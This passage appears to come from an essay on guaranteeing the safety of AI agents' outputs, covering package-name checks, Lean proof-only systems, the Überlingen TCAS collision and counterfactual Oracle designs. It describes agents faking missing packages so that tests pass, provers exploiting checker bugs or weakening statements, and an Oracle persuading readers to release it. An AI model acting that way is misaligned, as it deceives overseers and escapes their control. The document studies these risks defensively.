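Model developers can reduce the problem by further training, but this can make the model worse at programming. Spracklen and colleagues retrained the model DeepSeek Coder on answers without invented package names. Its rate of inventing names fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

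### A fixed list of allowed packages

An interface can instead reject every package name that is not on a fixed list. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) enforces such a list while the model is writing. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. When PackMonitor detects the command "pip install", it sets this probability to zero for any token that, added to the name so far, would not match the start of a name on the list. The model can end the name only when it matches an entry, so every completed name is on the list.

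When Liu and colleagues used a list of all 706,618 names on PyPI, the rate of invented package names across five models fell from between 3.25% and 8.39% to zero, and answers took 7% to 28% longer to generate. They tested only install commands in chat answers, so the result does not cover dependency files or agents carrying out tasks.

Their guarantee is only that the package name is on the list. If a model has written "google-" and is heading for the invented name "google-protobuf", PackMonitor makes it finish with a real name that starts with "google-", whether or not that package suits the task. When the list is the whole registry, "tabula" passes, as does any name an attacker registered before the list was compiled. Spracklen and colleagues therefore reject checks against a full list of packages. They consider a curated list of known good packages more effective, but blunt and in need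 of constant updating.

A curated list brings its curators inside the boundary, so the proof assumes that they choose well and that each listed name stays in trustworthy hands. The second assumption can fail without any change to the list. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports a weakness in npm's release system that exposed existing packages, which a curator might already have approved.

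The agent also loses access to new or obscure packages that the curators have not considered. The PackMonitor tests do not measure this loss. HumanEval scores stayed exactly the same, but the list contained all of PyPI, and PackMonitor does not interfere with ordinary code.

### Pinned versions with checksums

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and with a good method nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same checksum. A developer can record the exact version and checksum of every package in the dependency file, and the installer refuses any download that does not match. If a package's new owner or an attacker who alters the registry substitutes different code, the installation fails.

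This closes the gap between check and use, but it moves the boundary out to include the installer. The proof now assumes that the installer always compares checksums, that the file also pins each package's dependencies, and that the pinned code was suitable when someone pinned it. A checksum cannot establish suitability, so a developer who pins "tabula" 1.0.5 will get the wrong table formatter every time. If the agent both picks a package and records its checksum, the checksum shows only that later users receive the same code the agent received. A pinned package could also download more code while it runs, which its checksum would not cover.

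Pinning stops the agent from adding or upgrading packages without a review. It also delays security fixes, because the installer accepts only the old version. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, recommend pinning with checksums and human verification of every new package, so that a person still decides whether the package is suitable.

### A private registry

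A company can also run its own registry of inspected packages and let installers use nothing else. The registry is then inside the boundary and changes only when the company changes it. Spracklen and colleagues call this "a great practice" but warn that it is only as good as the methods for detecting bad packages.

The company must also ensure that installers never consult the public registry. This is an assumption about configuration, like the one behind seL4's integrity theorem. Churilov describes dependency confusion, a 2021 attack in which an outsider publishes a package with the same name as a company's internal one and the installer silently takes the public version. An administrator can check the configuration by blocking the public registry at the network and seeing whether installations still work.

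A closed registry restricts the agent most, because the agent can use only the packages the company has copied. It may then meet a project that it cannot set up correctly. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studies this situation with test projects that need a package the agent lacks the credentials to download. An agent might write a fake version of the missing package that makes the tests pass. Developers usually take passing tests as a sign that a project is set up properly, so a closed registry can replace the danger of unknown code with the danger of a fake package that nobody notices.

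### Why a specification of the file is not enough

The difficulty does not depend on packages. Let o be an agent's output, P the program that later reads it, and w everything else that affects P at that moment, such as the contents of a registry. The effect of the output is

P(o, w)

Suppose the effect is desirable when the registry is in state w₁ and harmful when it is in state w₂. A specification that depends only on o must either accept o in both states or reject it in both. If it accepts o, it cannot guarantee a good effect, however carefully it is written. The engineer can reject o, establish that w₂ will not occur, or change P so that it does not act in w₂. A private registry is meant to exclude w₂, and checksums change what P does when w₂ occurs.

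P must also stay the same. If an installer's next version checks a second registry by default, an old file can have a new effect. Specifying an output can therefore fix its effect only if engineers also specify the program that reads it, and only if that program and its dependencies do not change in ways that alter the effect.

The refund gate satisfied this condition fairly easily because its output went to one payment service with a narrow job. A coding agent's files may go to an installer, a test runner, a build server and programs the developer has not yet chosen. Under the PocketFlow theorem, a permitted tool call that writes a dependency file would count as one boundary event. When a developer runs the installer the next day, the resulting download is a downstream effect that no boundary event describes.

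It therefore helps to check packages at installation. If the installer compares checksums and refuses unknown names, the result can't become outdated before the package is installed. This also protects the project from names that a person mistyped, and it works whichever agent wrote the file. Once the installed code runs, however, it can do anything its permissions allow, so a sandbox is again needed to limit it.

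## AI systems that output only machine-checked proofs

The validity of a mathematical proof depends only on the proof and the rules of logic, whereas a harmless dependency file can become harmful when the contents of a registry change. An AI system could therefore have a very narrow action interface, in which people give it a mathematical statement, it returns a formal proof, and a small program accepts or rejects the proof. The system would send no emails, run no commands and write no explanations.

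### Why the checker need not trust the prover

In the Lean proof assistant, a user writes a statement in a formal language. A proof derives that statement from axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. An AI system may search for a proof by any method, but it must produce the whole derivation in elementary steps. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, then checks that each step follows the rules. Whether a proof passes depends only on its steps, not on who wrote it or how it was found.

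Like the PocketFlow theorem, the guarantee therefore covers every output that the AI could produce. It relies on far fewer assumptions about the environment, and none about customers, markets or other companies' software, because the kernel's verdict depends only on the output itself. The remaining assumptions are that the checker works, the axioms are consistent with one another, and the formal statement matches what people meant.

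The AI's outputs can still compromise the checker. A Lean source file can run programs while Lean processes it, so a malicious file could attack the computer that checks it. Operators therefore need to process these files in a sandbox. A prover could also exploit a bug in the checker, as the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. A second, independently written checker makes this harder because the same proof would have to exploit bugs in both.

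A valid proof can also do harm once people use it. For example, if an AI proved that some fast method breaks a common form of encryption, criminals could use the method. People can avoid this by not asking for proofs of such theorems, but only if they, rather than the AI, choose the statements to be proved.

The interface also cannot guarantee an answer, just as the refund gate cannot make a payment the agent never requests. In 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published results on 372 groups of related questions, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

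### Proving a different statement

The remaining assumption, that the formal statement matches what people meant, is the hardest to check, as it was for the airline's policy. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of open problems stated in Lean, sorts unfaithful statements by the source of the error. The translation of a clear informal statement may be wrong, the informal statement may lack detail, or it may not be what its writer intended.

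Translation errors can be very small. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The formula (a − b) + b = a is true in school algebra, but a formalizer who copies it into Lean with natural numbers gets a false statement, because a = 3 and b = 5 give 5 instead of 3.

A problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős illustrates missing detail. The website erdosproblems.com collects his open problems, and number 728 asks about factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains the theorem that AI systems eventually proved. Take any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < ½. There are infinitely many triples of whole numbers a, b and n such that:

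- a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!
- a + b − n lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.
- a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n.

Without the upper limits, the theorem is trivial. If a = b = n, then a + b − n is also n, so both products in the first condition are n! × n!, and each divides the other. The gap, n, exceeds C₁ log n once n is large enough. A proof of this version takes a few lines, and the kernel would accept it just as it accepts the proof of the version with the limits.

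The website's wording of the problem was vague, and nobody was sure what Erdős had intended. Kevin Barreto, who was running the AI systems, first obtained a proof of a version that might not have been the intended one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro then produced a further argument, and Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof on January 6, 2026. Mathematicians accepted this as a full solution and found no earlier one in the literature. They had to judge whether the theorem was the one Erdős wanted, because Lean cannot check that.

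The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations shows that even the official wording of a problem may miss what experts want. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an external force such as gravity. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether smooth solutions always exist or can "blow up", with the velocity becoming infinite. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof of blow-up. The proof uses an external force built to produce the blow-up. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that option C of the official problem statement allows this.

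Most experts had in mind the equations without a force (f = 0). Three mathematicians soon posted a proof that OpenAI's blow-up disappears without the force, so the method cannot settle that case. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the Clay problem settled but the main problem still open. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach with a force, replies that including a force makes sense because every known fluid is subject to one. Comparing the Lean code with the official text would not reveal this disagreement, because a faithful translation of option C includes the force.

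### A Lean proof and a paper that differ

A published result usually comes with a written paper, and readers may assume that a Lean proof confirms the paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show with a school-level example why it may not. They start from a true statement:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1

They then give a wrong proof, which factors the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the original expression is 1, but this product is −1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn the wrong proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's approval of that proof therefore doesn't support the original argument.

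Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between paper and code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using the derivatives of another function, F, up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem requires the derivatives of F up to order m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. The paper and the code also give different bounds, with different arguments, in an estimate of the fluid's pressure.

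The mismatch does not show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is. Both series in the lemma converge, so the paper's bound may well be right. Bastounis and colleagues also accept that the Lean code proves the final theorem. But a mathematician who uses the paper's lemma in other work is relying on a statement that Lean has not checked. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy and that the team noticed it only after two weeks of detailed checking.

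Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, and that doing so is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a question that no program can always answer. This rules out a perfect automatic translator. It does not stop an expert from checking that one statement and its definitions are right, which is all that a proof-only system needs. The larger difficulty is the written paper, which may not match the formal proof. A system that returns only the formal proof avoids this mismatch, but gives mathematicians a derivation that few people can read.

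### Keeping the statement out of the prover's hands

Several projects use Comparator, a checking tool for Lean, to stop a prover from changing the statement it was asked to prove. People write one file with the statement and its definitions, and the AI submits another with its proof. Comparator accepts the submission only if it proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes Lean's kernel check. The prover therefore cannot weaken a condition, redefine a symbol, add the desired conclusion as an axiom or leave a gap marked "sorry", Lean's keyword for a missing proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open Erdős problems, counts an answer as a solution only if Comparator accepts it.

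OpenAI used similar safeguards in August 2026, when it released ten mathematical results with a Lean proof for each. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the proofs used only Lean's three standard axioms, that Comparator provided an independent check, and that OpenAI listed the statements that people should read. The list matters because Comparator tests whether two formal statements match, so a person still has to read the approved one.

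AI provers can also help find bad statements. The maintainers of the *Formal Conjectures* collection run provers on it periodically, and each run either solves a problem or identifies a faulty statement for revision. A short proof of a famous open problem strongly suggests that the formal statement is too weak. This method is less likely to find errors that leave a statement difficult, because no suspicious proof appears. Several attempts to formalize Erdős problem 978 led people to refine its original informal wording.

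Even so, projects can overstate what a Lean proof establishes. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a system that formalized seven theorems from two AI-assisted papers on Erdős problems, subject to seven automatic checks. It cites a Google DeepMind trial in which only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions were "meaningfully correct", and claims that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. Lean would reject the invalid arguments, but it would accept a valid proof of a misread problem. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, makes this point about weakened formalizations. It also reports that eight of the 13 problems the trial addressed already had solutions in the literature, which a proof checker cannot detect either.

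### The October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, only some of them with Lean proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 formalized solutions among the 372 problems, about a third. The mathematician Melissa Lee, in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), writes that OpenAI claimed to have formalized 300 of the main results. That is about 42% of the manuscripts, the share that Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives. The two shares probably differ because the first is based on problems and the second on papers, and several papers may address the same problem.

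OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the unformalized results could contain errors. It promised to correct any errors quickly and keep the earlier versions public. It withdrew the first three manuscripts the day after release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The blogger thezvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that none of the three had a Lean proof.

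Lean rejects a derivation at the first step where a wrong sign matters. The withdrawals are therefore what one would expect, but three papers are too few to show how often the unformalized results are wrong. Lee reports that OpenAI amended several more papers because mistakes invalidated their results, but does not say whether any of those had Lean proofs. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones, and is concerned about the majority that have not been verified in Lean.

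thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found more of them. This argument has some weight, but many of the papers are over 100 pages long and some are barely readable. One of Lee's senior colleagues, who knew the problem well, could not follow the paper that claimed to solve it. The number of known errors may be low partly because few people have managed to check the papers.

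To review the formalized results, readers can leave the derivation to the kernel and examine the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter. Some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself, and OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the model did pose them, no earlier statement of those results exists, and readers have to work out from the formal text what each theorem says and whether it is interesting.

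### Whether checkable outputs are useful enough

Even if the statements are right and the checker is sound, proofs may not be enough. In "AGI Ruin" (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that somebody must use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", which would stop everyone else from later building an AI that kills all humans. He claims that no AI output capable of accomplishing this can be made safe by having humans check it first. In his view, a useful plan would draw on facts about the world that people don't know, so they could not foresee its results, and a system whose plans they fully understood would be too weak to help.

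This argument works well against plans but poorly against proofs, because a kernel can check a proof without anyone predicting its consequences. For proofs, Yudkowsky needs the separate claim that no theorem would be important enough. In a note on an AI that only reports whether a statement of set theory has a proof, he thinks that such a system might be safe, but sees no way to use it to save the world.

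Proofs can be very valuable even if they don't enable any single decisive act. People already use proved software, such as seL4 and CompCert, where faults have serious consequences. A major reason such software is rare is the labor of writing the proofs. OpenAI's October results in mathematics took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. If proofs about software took as little computing, engineers could prove many more of the programs that hospitals, banks and power grids depend on. The October results are not yet comparable evidence of practical value. One lowers the best known exponent for multiplying large matrices from about 2.37 to 2.25, a striking theoretical gain, but thezvi notes that nobody has found a practical case where the new method is faster.

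The value of a proof also depends on what people want from it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct but have learned very little from its 166 pages. Those who hoped for new ideas about fluids got little. A company that installs a proved compiler gets what it wants, because it needs the compiler to be correct but doesn't need to understand why it is.

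Part of the boundary problem returns, however, when the output is software. A program delivered with its proof will run on real hardware and act on other systems, where an assumption behind the proof may fail, as happened with Chapar. Safety then depends on more than the kernel, unlike in the case of the factorial theorem.

Supporters of the reply to Yudkowsky would need to name particular theorems and specifications, show that experts can agree on them, and show that the proved software withstands attacks by capable AI systems. They would also need to explain what protects people from attacks that don't exploit software faults, such as deception or a new disease, by an AI that someone else runs without the interface. Yudkowsky's claim that no theorem would save the world is universal, so one convincing proposal would refute it. His side could make the claim more plausible by showing that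 each of the best proposals leaves people exposed to such attacks. It would also have to show that a single pivotal act is necessary, because someone who expects safety to come from many smaller improvements could accept the claim and still want the proofs.

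## Collision warnings that pilots must follow

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is a computer aboard an airliner that tracks nearby aircraft and issues spoken commands to the crew. Its action interface is about as narrow as possible, but the requirement that aircraft do not collide depends on what pilots do after hearing a command. A proof checker, by contrast, accepts or rejects a proof without anyone's cooperation. Aviation authorities have specified, measured and investigated this dependence on pilots for decades, which makes TCAS a good case for asking whether a human reader can be part of a verified system.

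### A few coordinated commands

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of other aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and recalculates every second the time until each one comes closest. At cruising altitude, it issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") when 48 seconds remain, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", which calls for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. It can later strengthen this to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one advises a climb and the other a descent.

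In the 1990s Nancy Leveson and colleagues wrote a formal specification of this logic, which let engineers check whether the rules covered every situation without contradicting one another. In Zave and Jackson's scheme, this specification is S, and K has to include a statement about pilots. One such statement, from international training guidance, is that the pilot starts to respond in the right direction within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of about a quarter of that of free fall (¼ g).

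### The collision near Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger plane were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses over southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision from the flight recorders, radar data and a memory chip in the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

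A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and was mostly occupied with a delayed Airbus approaching another airport. Technicians had switched off the visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines for maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his screen and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

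| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders a quick descent because of crossing traffic | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the descent begins | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain switches off the autopilot about two seconds later and descends |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order | |
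| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent"; the captain complies |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the descent continues | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no assigned duties on this flight, told the others that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

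The BFU concluded that both TCAS computers had worked as designed. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, showed that the first pair of advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The specification therefore held and the two advisories were compatible. The requirement failed because the assumption about pilots held only for the Boeing's crew, not the Tupolev's.

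The Boeing's advisory also helped to cause the collision. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so the logic sent it down to keep the flight paths from crossing. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended as it did, it would have been about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev at the time of the collision. The advisory was correct if both crews followed their instructions, but because only the Boeing's crew did, it was worse than no advisory.

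TCAS could in principle have reversed the advisories and told the Boeing to climb. Frequent reversals would make pilots lose trust in the system, so its designers allowed one only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate and remained too close together for a reversal. Engineers had developed a modification, CP 112, before the accident. According to Eurocontrol's analysis, it would have triggered a reversal and separated the aircraft sufficiently despite the other crew's disobedience, provided that the Boeing's crew followed the new command.

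### Rules that contradicted one another

BFU judged the Tupolev's crew experienced and competent, and considered the instructor's decision understandable from his point of view. The controller had mentioned the conflicting traffic and sounded urgent, and the descent had already begun when TCAS called for a climb. The instructor may not have known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite command. BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

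The crew's documents were unclear. The Tupolev's flight manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument, but it also prohibited maneuvers opposite to an advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, left pilots free to use their best judgment. The crew also had not practiced responding to TCAS in a simulator, because their airline had no simulator equipped with it.

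All of this was documented before the accident. Van Lamsweerde recommends supposing that an assumption is false and looking for possible causes. An engineer who did this for the assumption about pilots could have found the problem by reading the manuals and asking what a crew should do when the controller and TCAS disagree. Analyzing the TCAS logic alone would not have raised that question, because the controller's spoken instructions were not an input to it.

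In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories even when a controller instructs otherwise. In 2004 it added that pilots should never maneuver opposite to an advisory, and asked for clearer rules, better training and an automatic link to inform controllers of each advisory. ICAO now requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory unless the aircraft faces a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall, according to OPSGROUP, an information network for flight crews.

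### A pilot inside the formal model

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a successor called ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018. Its core is a large table that scores every possible advisory for each situation. The developers computed the scores from a probabilistic model of flight, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for an alert. The system picks the advisory with the best expected score.

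*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) describes a direct proof about this table as infeasible, because the table divides a five-dimensional space into 29,212,664 regions, which gives at least half a trillion cases. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had avoided this problem by proving which advisories are safe in which situations without reference to the table, so that engineers could then compare the table with the result.

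Their proof needs a model of the pilot, and the ACAS X specification provides the numbers. For an ordinary advisory, it assumes a delay of five seconds and then an acceleration of at least ¼ g until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed. For a strengthened advisory, it assumes three seconds and ⅓ g. The pilot may always climb harder than the advisory requires, so a single command permits infinitely many flight paths.

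A near collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same altitude, the other one flies level, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second:

- For 5 seconds, the aircraft does not climb.
- Over the next 3.1 seconds, it accelerates at about 8 feet per second squared, reaches 25 feet per second and rises 39 feet.
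- It rises the remaining 61 feet in 2.4 seconds.

The aircraft is therefore 100 feet above the other one about 10.6 seconds after the advisory. The advisory is safe if the two will come within 500 feet horizontally after 12 seconds, but not if they will do so after 9. A safe region is the set of all situations in which an advisory is safe in this sense. Safety also depends on the pilot's reaction time. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to react instead of 5, the aircraft needs 15.6 seconds, so the advisory is no longer safe in the 12-second case.

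*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the theorem for the simplest version of the model in this form:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

L means that the current advisory is safe and that no further advisory will be needed, and init contains simple conditions, such as that distances are not negative. The expression in square brackets describes one round of an encounter, and the star repeats it any number of times. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test ?L, or keeps the old one (skip). The pilot then chooses an acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move. The theorem is that if L holds at the start, there is no near collision (nocol) after any number of rounds. L is the invariant, like the inequality for the refund gate, because a new advisory has to satisfy it and compliant flying preserves it.

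According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the proof took hundreds of hours of human interaction with the prover, whereas a newer method derives a usable formula for the safe region automatically.

The theorem covers only systems whose advisories pass the test, and the ACAS X table isn't guaranteed to pass it. When Jeannin and colleagues compared their regions with a version of the real system, some of its advisories conflicted with the theorem. Some disagreement is expected, because the table maximizes an average while the theorem requires safety in every compliant case. If a collision is very unlikely, the best average score may come from a weak advisory or none. A conflict with L is also not always a fault, since L requires the first advisory to suffice forever, and the real system can strengthen or reverse its command later. Jeannin and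 colleagues therefore also defined "safeable" situations, in which the pilot follows one advisory for a limited time and a later one can still prevent a near collision. The advisories that fail this weaker test are the ones worth examining.

### The other pilot as an opponent

The early proofs assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line, but neither aircraft did at Überlingen. Cleaveland and colleagues drop this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. The other pilot may accelerate up or down, and in some of the models also turn, within fixed limits. A proof that holds for the worst of these maneuvers also covers a pilot who is confused or who obeys a controller instead of TCAS.

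This removes half of the assumption about readers, because only one of the two crews has to respond properly. However, that crew's aircraft must be able to overcome the other's worst maneuvers, since nobody can dodge an aircraft that is more agile in every respect. The conclusion is also weaker, because Jeannin and colleagues proved that every way of complying with a safe advisory avoids a near collision, while Cleaveland and colleagues proved only that the pilot always has some maneuver that avoids it, which the pilot still has to fly.

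No version of the theorem covers a pilot who descends when told to climb, and a proof does not remove every other source of risk. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which uses reinforcement learning to search simulations for likely failures, attributes the remaining risk in ACAS X to noisy sensors, slow pilots and the need to keep the number of alerts acceptable.

### How often pilots comply

Unlike most assumptions about readers, the assumption that pilots follow resolution advisories can be checked with radar recordings. *What's Going On Up There?*, by the Eurocontrol analysts Drozdowski and Michalski, examines a year of recordings from the core of European airspace, covering nine million flight hours. It reports that pilots followed only 38% of resolution advisories. In 58% of cases they did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA, the international federation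 of air traffic controllers' associations, puts the share of opposite maneuvers in the same study at 34%.

Some of these advisories probably ended before a pilot who used the permitted five seconds could have done much. Pilots did markedly better on advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, though they still flew almost a third of them incorrectly. But FlightGlobal reports that compliance with "climb" and "descend", the two commands at Überlingen, never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted. About half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, even with the generous margin the analysts allowed.

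The study did not examine why pilots failed to comply, and Eurocontrol says it is not well placed to determine how much safety suffers. A pilot who could see the other aircraft may have had a reason that radar data cannot show. The compliance rate also depends on how strictly compliance is defined. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that, in a set of experimental runs, pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied throughout in only 68% of the runs. Both figures fall short of the full compliance that the theorem assumes.

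As a rough illustration, if each of two crews complied 38% of the time, independently of the other, both would comply in 14% of encounters and at least one would in 62%. Real crews are not independent, and a crew that flies the wrong way can undo the other's maneuver. Even so, the calculation shows why a design that needs only one compliant crew is much better than one that needs two.

Some aircraft don't issue these commands. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found aircraft flying daily with TCAS out of service or set to give traffic advisories only. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, reports that about 50 aircraft a day were set to traffic advisories only.

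TCAS nevertheless prevents accidents. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2022) reports that safety studies confirmed a significant benefit, but that poor pilot responses would seriously degrade it. Both statements can be true because TCAS is a last resort. Controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and many advisories concern aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. To estimate the risk to passengers, engineers have to combine the theorem with measurements of how pilots behave. Aviation is one of the few fields that has such measurements.

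Pritchett and Fleming found that a training program helped, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots train for the rarer and more demanding commands, in which the aircraft cross each other's altitude, only about 30% of the time. Airbus offers a function that helps the crew follow an advisory through the autopilot. Such automation moves the response inside the system boundary. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, however, automatic responses made full compliance more common but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance when the command was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

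### What an open-ended agent would lack

The assumption about pilots was specific enough to state, test and improve because the warnings used a small set of messages, pilots were trained to read them, a rule settled which instruction took precedence, and failures were investigated. Few of these conditions hold when an AI agent writes freely to customers or colleagues.

ACAS X has 16 advisories and a message that the conflict is over. Each advisory has one correct response, expressed in feet per minute, so engineers can define compliance and check it with radar. An agent's emails have no specified correct responses. A customer who reads "your claim needs further documents" might send the documents, give up or phone a lawyer.

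Airlines can train pilots because they know the messages in advance and know who will receive them. Even so, *TCAS RA Survey* found that about 5% of pilots in cases where a crew did not follow an advisory had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. An agent's operator could train a few clerks to handle a few kinds of request, but not the public to read messages that nobody has written yet.

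The rule of precedence would be the most dangerous condition to copy for AI agents. BFU justified it by arguing that in the last seconds before a collision, pilots have no better basis for a decision than TCAS. This is plausible for a system with few commands, a specified logic and one purpose. If staff had to obey an AI agent, the agent in the refund example could make payments through the clerk, outside the gate. Letting staff refuse is safer, but the proof must then assume that they will refuse at the right times. The agent may also influence their judgment through its choice of words, which TCAS cannot do.

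TCAS can still weaken the assumption about how pilots respond to it, but only slowly. Pilots who receive too many unnecessary alerts may stop trusting them, so the designers limited reversals and the developers of ACAS X tried to reduce needless warnings. Airlines can watch for such a decline in their flight data. The airline association IATA explains how in *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, guidance it wrote with Eurocontrol.

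An operator could copy much of this monitoring by recording every message an agent sends and what its recipients do next, but failures would be harder to find. After Überlingen, investigators had wreckage, cockpit voice recordings and a second-by-second record of both commands. A customer who believes an agent's false statement about a refund may never complain, in which case nobody would know to investigate.

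## Answers read by people

Ordinary text, unlike a collision warning, has no single correct response. Suppose an AI system can only answer questions, and its only action is to return a string to the person who asked. Engineers could prove that nothing else leaves the system, whatever the language model outputs. The specification would still permit a false answer, or one that talks the reader into sending money to a stranger, because it leaves out content-level properties, as the PocketFlow proof does.

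Researchers call such a system an Oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst case, in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release it, and release brings the highest possible reward. An Oracle that maximizes reward would give that answer, even if its confinement is otherwise perfect. They propose two designs, one that changes which answers earn a reward and one that limits the choice of answers.

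### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

In the first design, the counterfactual Oracle, chance decides what happens to each answer. Usually the Oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. With a small probability, however, an "erasure" occurs. In that case nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. The reward is

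R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity that people asked about, o is the Oracle's answer, and I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)². If a company's profit will be 4 or 8 with equal probability, the answer 6 has an expected score of −4 and the answer 8 has −8.

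When people read the Oracle's answer, its reward is already fixed at zero, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. It can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, and then the wording cannot change F. The Oracle therefore does best by giving its honest expectation of F in a world where nobody reads the answer.

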